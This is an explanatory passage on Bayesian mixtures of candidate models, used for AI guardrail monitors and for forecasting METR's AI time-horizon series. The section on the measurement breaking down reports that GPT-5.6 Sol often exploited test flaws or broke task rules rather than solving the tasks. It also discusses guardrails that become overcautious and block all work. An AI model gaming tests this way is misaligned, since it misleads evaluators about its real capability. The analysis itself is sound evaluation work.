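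A learned agent can defer exactly when the ideal agent does and still act unsafely the rest of the time. Suppose two environments are equally likely, and the first of two actions succeeds only in the first environment while the second succeeds only in the second. The ideal agent is indifferent and takes the first action by convention. A learned agent that rates the second action very slightly higher takes that one instead. Neither agent defers, but in the first environment the ideal agent always succeeds and the learned one always fails. In the second environment the results are reversed, so the two agents do equally well on average.

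### Choices for an operator

The harm threshold should reflect how many actions the agent will take. In the bandit, a 10% risk on each of 25 actions gives a 93% chance of death. To keep the total chance of a serious accident below 5% over 1,000 independent tasks, the risk per task must be at most about 0.005%. The monitor's lowest candidate predicts 1%, so a guardrail with a 0.005% threshold would block every task. To use a threshold this low, an operator needs candidates that predict equally low rates and enough data to make them credible.

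The operator should set α to the smallest prior weight among the candidates worth protecting, multiplied by the acceptable chance of failure. The drawback of adding many candidates of doubtful value is that each candidate gets less weight, so α has to be smaller.

When a test rejects the whole list, the guardrail should switch to a fallback that the operator chose beforehand. Blocking every action is safe only if doing nothing is safe, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may do more damage than one that finishes. Sending every task to human review can be wasteful. With the monitor's losses, reviewing every task is worse than reviewing none, and reviewing only long tasks gives the lowest loss. The operator can often tell which tasks to review from the alternative that won the bet against the list.

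Excess caution is hard to correct because a guardrail can block the evidence against it. Suppose the list includes a candidate that copies the 10% candidate for the first 1,000 tasks and then predicts a violation every time. Both fit the first 1,000 results equally well, so those results don't change their relative weights. If the copy started with 2% of the weight and the original with 30%, the guardrail keeps both and blocks task 1,001. Because that task never runs, the log gains no evidence against the copy, and the guardrail blocks every later task too. Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour as one way to limit this overcaution. A company can do something similar by running a small random sample of blocked tasks in a sandbox or under close supervision and adding the results to the log.

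## Forecasting the length of tasks that AI systems can complete

We could check every forecast in the monitor's example because we knew the true violation rates. In a real series, nobody knows the true process, and the measurements may also be wrong. METR, a research non-profit, produces one such series, the 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate.

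### What the series measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. AI models attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score. METR pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks and records their times, and it relies on estimates for the rest. For each AI model, it then fits the chance of success on a task that takes people time t:

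chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model's chance of success is one half, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours, a misreading that METR (2026) corrected in January. Nor does it mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours. Of the tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

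The last model METR added to the series, on 8 May 2026, was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It is also the last point in Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 re-analysis of the data, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that the Mythos model's horizon is 16 hours or more and that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

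### Three doubling times

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three estimates of how long the horizon takes to double, depending on where the data start. Each can serve as a candidate model. If the horizon starts at Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and doubles every D days, the forecast for d days after that model's release is 320 × 2^(d/D) minutes.

| Doubling time | Models used | After 73 days | After one year | After two years |
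|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | Since 2019 | 6.9 hours | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| 130.8 days | Since 2023 | 7.9 hours | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| 88.6 days | Since 2024 | 9.4 hours | 93 hours | 1,610 hours |

With equal weights on the three curves, the mean forecast for late November 2026, one year ahead, is 50 hours. Weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, from the slowest curve to the fastest, lower it to 32 hours, and the reverse weights raise it to 69. The fastest curve supplies 62% of the equal-weight mean after one year and 83% after two, so the mean depends mostly on how much weight the forecaster gives that curve.

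These candidates are less varied than they look, because the same recent models appear in all three estimates. They also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The newer figure has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, which implies a forecast of 26 to 57 hours after one year. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of about five months on a separate benchmark, which lies between the two slower candidates, but it used a language model to estimate how long the tasks would take humans.

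### Curves that bend

All three candidates assume a constant doubling time. It could instead start at 130.8 days and then grow or shrink by 10% with each doubling.

| Growth | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 32 hours | 134 hours | 445 hours |
| Constant doubling time | 37 hours | 255 hours | 1,770 hours |
| Accelerating | 46 hours | 1,150 hours | 820,000 hours |

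After 73 days, all three curves give forecasts between 7.8 and 7.9 hours, so an early result can't distinguish them. By the third year, their forecasts differ greatly. The accelerating curve reaches infinity after 1,308 days, or about 3.6 years, and from then on the mixture's mean is infinite even if that curve has only 1% of the weight.

Forecasts of the date when AI systems will reach a given task length are more stable. The slowing curve reaches 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, after 792 days, the constant curve after 650 and the accelerating curve after 533. But a curve that levels off below that length never reaches it, so medians and ranges are still safer than means.

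There are arguments both that growth will slow and that it will accelerate. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The usual argument for acceleration is that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI will ever exist, the curve must reach infinity in a finite time.

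AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, used a mixture of this kind to forecast when AI would fully automate coding. One of its forecasters gave accelerating growth a 45% probability, before counting any help AI might give to AI research. In the accelerating case, each doubling of task length took 10% less time than the last.

In June 2025, the pseudonymous writer titotal attacked this forecast in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. *The practical value of flawed models* replied that much of the critique concerned the accelerating curve and its lack of justification. Its author had already found the curve suspicious and run the forecasters' code with the probability of acceleration set to about zero. The forecasters' *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* admitted a few mistakes but rejected most of the criticisms.

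They later replaced the model with *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which forecast full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had. Much of that change came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before coding is fully automated, so the new forecast doesn't settle the argument about the curve.

METR's data fit several growth curves about equally well. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four: constant exponential growth, two kinds of acceleration, and a curve that levels off. Their average squared errors were nearly identical, at 0.067, and their total log scores on left-out data differed by at most about six points. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the alternatives would probably fit the older data badly. Moss then refitted all four using data back to 2019, and the scores still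 differed by only about three points.

Forecasters therefore have to choose the weights using information from outside the series. In one example, Moss divides the weight equally between the two accelerating curves and asks when AI will complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that would take a human 125 years. The mean date is April 2031 for a randomly chosen task of that length, or June 2030 for one of average difficulty. Assuming constant exponential growth instead moves the dates about 1.7 years later, so the choice of curves affects the forecast about twice as much as the definition of reliability does.

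### Scoring the forecast on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5. METR's estimate, as corrected in March, was 11 hours 59 minutes. The three constant doubling times had implied 6.9, 7.9 and 9.4 hours, all too low.

To score the candidates, we need a spread around each forecast. Suppose the natural logarithm of the measured horizon varies around each curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, so errors of a factor of 1.6 are ordinary. If the two models' errors are independent, their published uncertainties combine to about this standard deviation. With equal prior weights, Bayes' rule then gives posterior weights of 25% to the slowest candidate, 33% to the middle one and 42% to the fastest.

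This change is small, far too small to reject the class. An alternative with the same spread, centred on 12 hours, would beat the fastest candidate by only 0.11 nats, and rejecting a whole list at the 1% level requires 4.6. A forecaster who assumed a standard deviation of 0.2 would give the fastest candidate 79% of the weight after this one result. They would appear to have learned a lot about growth, but only because they were overconfident about the measurement.

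Measured time horizons should be given wide uncertainty ranges. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the choice of tasks often makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, or about 6 to 24 hours for Opus 4.6. That range includes all three forecasts. The critique *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, even though Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly more capable.

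Reasonable changes to the analysis move the result back among the forecasts:

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Treating all tasks under 15 minutes as successes | about 9 hours |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Using only private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the second row, giving a model more successes lowers its horizon, which looks odd. This happens because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve extends further into long tasks. On the private-task figure, the weights become 35%, 35% and 30%, and the fastest candidate falls from first to last.

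The method also changed between the two measurements. On 3 March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent models' horizons, and some fell by up to 20%. METR estimated 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 before the correction and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 after it, but a fair score needs both values from the same version of the method. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's value by 10%, the three forecasts would become 6.2, 7.1 and 8.5 hours.

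The second result, from Mythos Preview, is only a lower bound of 16 hours, so we can score each candidate by the probability it assigned to a horizon at least that long. On 8 May, 165 days after the release of Opus 4.5, the candidates imply horizons of 9.5, 12.8 and 19.4 hours, and the probabilities are about 15%, 33% and 65%. The weights then become 9%, 26% and 65%.

This favours fast growth, though less than the weights suggest. Both scores start from the same value for Opus 4.5, so if that value was too low by chance, both later models would seem to show fast growth. The two results also come from mostly the same tasks, and the second is at the limit of what the suite can measure.

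### A forecast of a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that a plateau fits the data about as well as exponential growth does. They fitted a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off) to data from 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth in the horizon starts to slow, was 6 June 2025.

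The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve. This comparison unfairly favours the sigmoid, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted their curve to minimise squared errors in minutes, which depend mostly on the models with the longest horizons, while METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Both scores also come from the data used to fit the curves. METR also cautions that when the data cover only the early part of a sigmoid, small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

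Later results are strong evidence against this simple version. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. In the data that Ge and colleagues used, the leading horizons around June 2025 were about 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on the same set of tasks, and Opus 4.6 reached 719 minutes on the larger set. Even on private tasks, Opus 4.6 reached 431 minutes, about twice the implied ceiling.

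Ge and colleagues also propose a more careful model, in which the horizon depends on the product of two sigmoids, one for the base model's ability and one for the gain from training it to reason at length. The horizon can keep growing while one sigmoid levels off if the other is still rising. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning, so the model predicts a plateau unless there is another breakthrough of similar size.

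The plateau model's forecasts stay close to METR's exponential curve until about July 2026, so earlier results can't be used to choose between them. METR has not added a model to the series since May. The paper presents the plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast, and a forecaster could reasonably keep it among the candidate models with modest weight.

A related series gives some evidence against the first component. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning, which is close to what Ge and colleagues mean by base ability. From data up to April 2026, the same researchers' median forecast was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now estimate that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Such a jump would be surprising if base ability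 had levelled off after 2024. But Astra is also near the top of that test's range, and the tasks differ from METR's.

### Whether every doubling is the same size

The growth curves also assume that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty, since METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

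Nguyen and Fithian compared their two statistical models with the better of METR's versions, using five-fold cross-validation, which tests each model on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. Both of their models had better average scores on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the fitted curves for the strongest AI models are almost the same. The re-analysis therefore changes the estimates for earlier AI models more than those for current ones. It doesn't challenge the exponential trend.

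They also estimated each AI model's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost reproduce METR's published horizons. A forecaster can therefore treat METR's series as a good index of ability on these tasks, even where its values in minutes are inaccurate. This match may not hold beyond the longest current tasks, which take people up to 30 hours. If difficulty rises more steeply with length beyond that point, steady progress in ability will look like slowing growth in the horizon.

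Repeated attempts at the same task provide less evidence than the same number of independent attempts would. When one AI model attempts a task several times, the attempts all succeed or all fail in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they were independent. Adding new tasks therefore reduces the uncertainty more than rerunning existing ones. The new tasks must be long, because METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

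### When the measurement breaks down

On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published three very different estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimates differ in how they score attempts in which the model exploited flaws in the tests or broke their rules instead of solving the tasks. The model did this often, and METR detected it more often than for any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

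For that date, the three constant doubling times imply horizons of 11.3, 16.6 and 28.4 hours. The last column lists the candidates' weights after each possible result, ordered from the slowest candidate to the fastest. The calculation starts from equal weights and uses the same standard deviation of 0.5.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | METR's estimate (95% interval) | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|
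| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 52%, 39%, 9% |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 1%, 7%, 92% |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Under 1%, under 1%, over 99% |

The first treatment is METR's standard one, and its result matches the slowest candidate exactly. Using either of the other two treatments would make the fastest candidate nearly certain. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judges from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model isn't far beyond its rivals.

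The candidates lack a model of the measurement, which would allow for a score that no longer reflects how long a task the AI system can complete. Adding another growth curve wouldn't help. One with a doubling time of 38 days would fit a horizon of 270 hours, but it would attribute a failure of the test to faster progress. Without a measurement model, the forecaster should leave the weights unchanged or report the range of weights across the three treatments.

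Gaps in the series can also mislead forecasters. In a stored copy of its results page from August, METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a published horizon, and it warns against treating the series as a complete record of the most capable systems. If the strongest models are the hardest to measure, the published points will understate growth. Forecasters should therefore specify whether they are predicting the next value METR publishes or the ability of the best model in existence.

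### Running such a forecast

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge anyone's accuracy, and they recommend comparing predictions systematically with outcomes. Language models drafted this RAND report and researchers checked it. Comparing a mixture's predictions with outcomes requires the forecaster to publish, before the next result, the candidate models, their weights and spreads, and the version of the measurement that will count. Readers who disagree with the weights can then substitute their own.

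The forecaster should score each result in order and keep the old forecasts visible. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* is a good example by a METR employee, who made forecasts for 2026 when Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon and only a month later judged those for software engineering much too conservative. The trend since 2019 had implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, about the same as the slowest candidate here. Bayes' rule with wide spreads is a sensible start with so few results, since stacking would need many more.

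Like the monitor, the forecaster should give some weight to outcomes that no listed candidate predicts. Suppose the forecaster gives 10% to a candidate that spreads its probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 1 hour to 10,000 hours. If METR had confirmed a horizon above 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, the mixture's log loss would have been 3.2 nats, compared with 13.7 for the three growth curves alone. Ordinary results quickly reduce this candidate's weight, and the Opus 4.6 result alone would cut it to about 2%. The forecaster should therefore set a minimum weight for it, much as Fixed Share does.

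The last item to publish is a rule for rebuilding the list. Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers for reassessing a forecast, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. For this series, suitable triggers would be a new task suite, a change in the scoring method, a reserve that holds more than half the weight, or a leading AI model that passes the limit of reliable measurement. Mythos Preview reached that limit in May 2026, so the three-curve mixture is already due for rebuilding, starting with a test that includes longer tasks.
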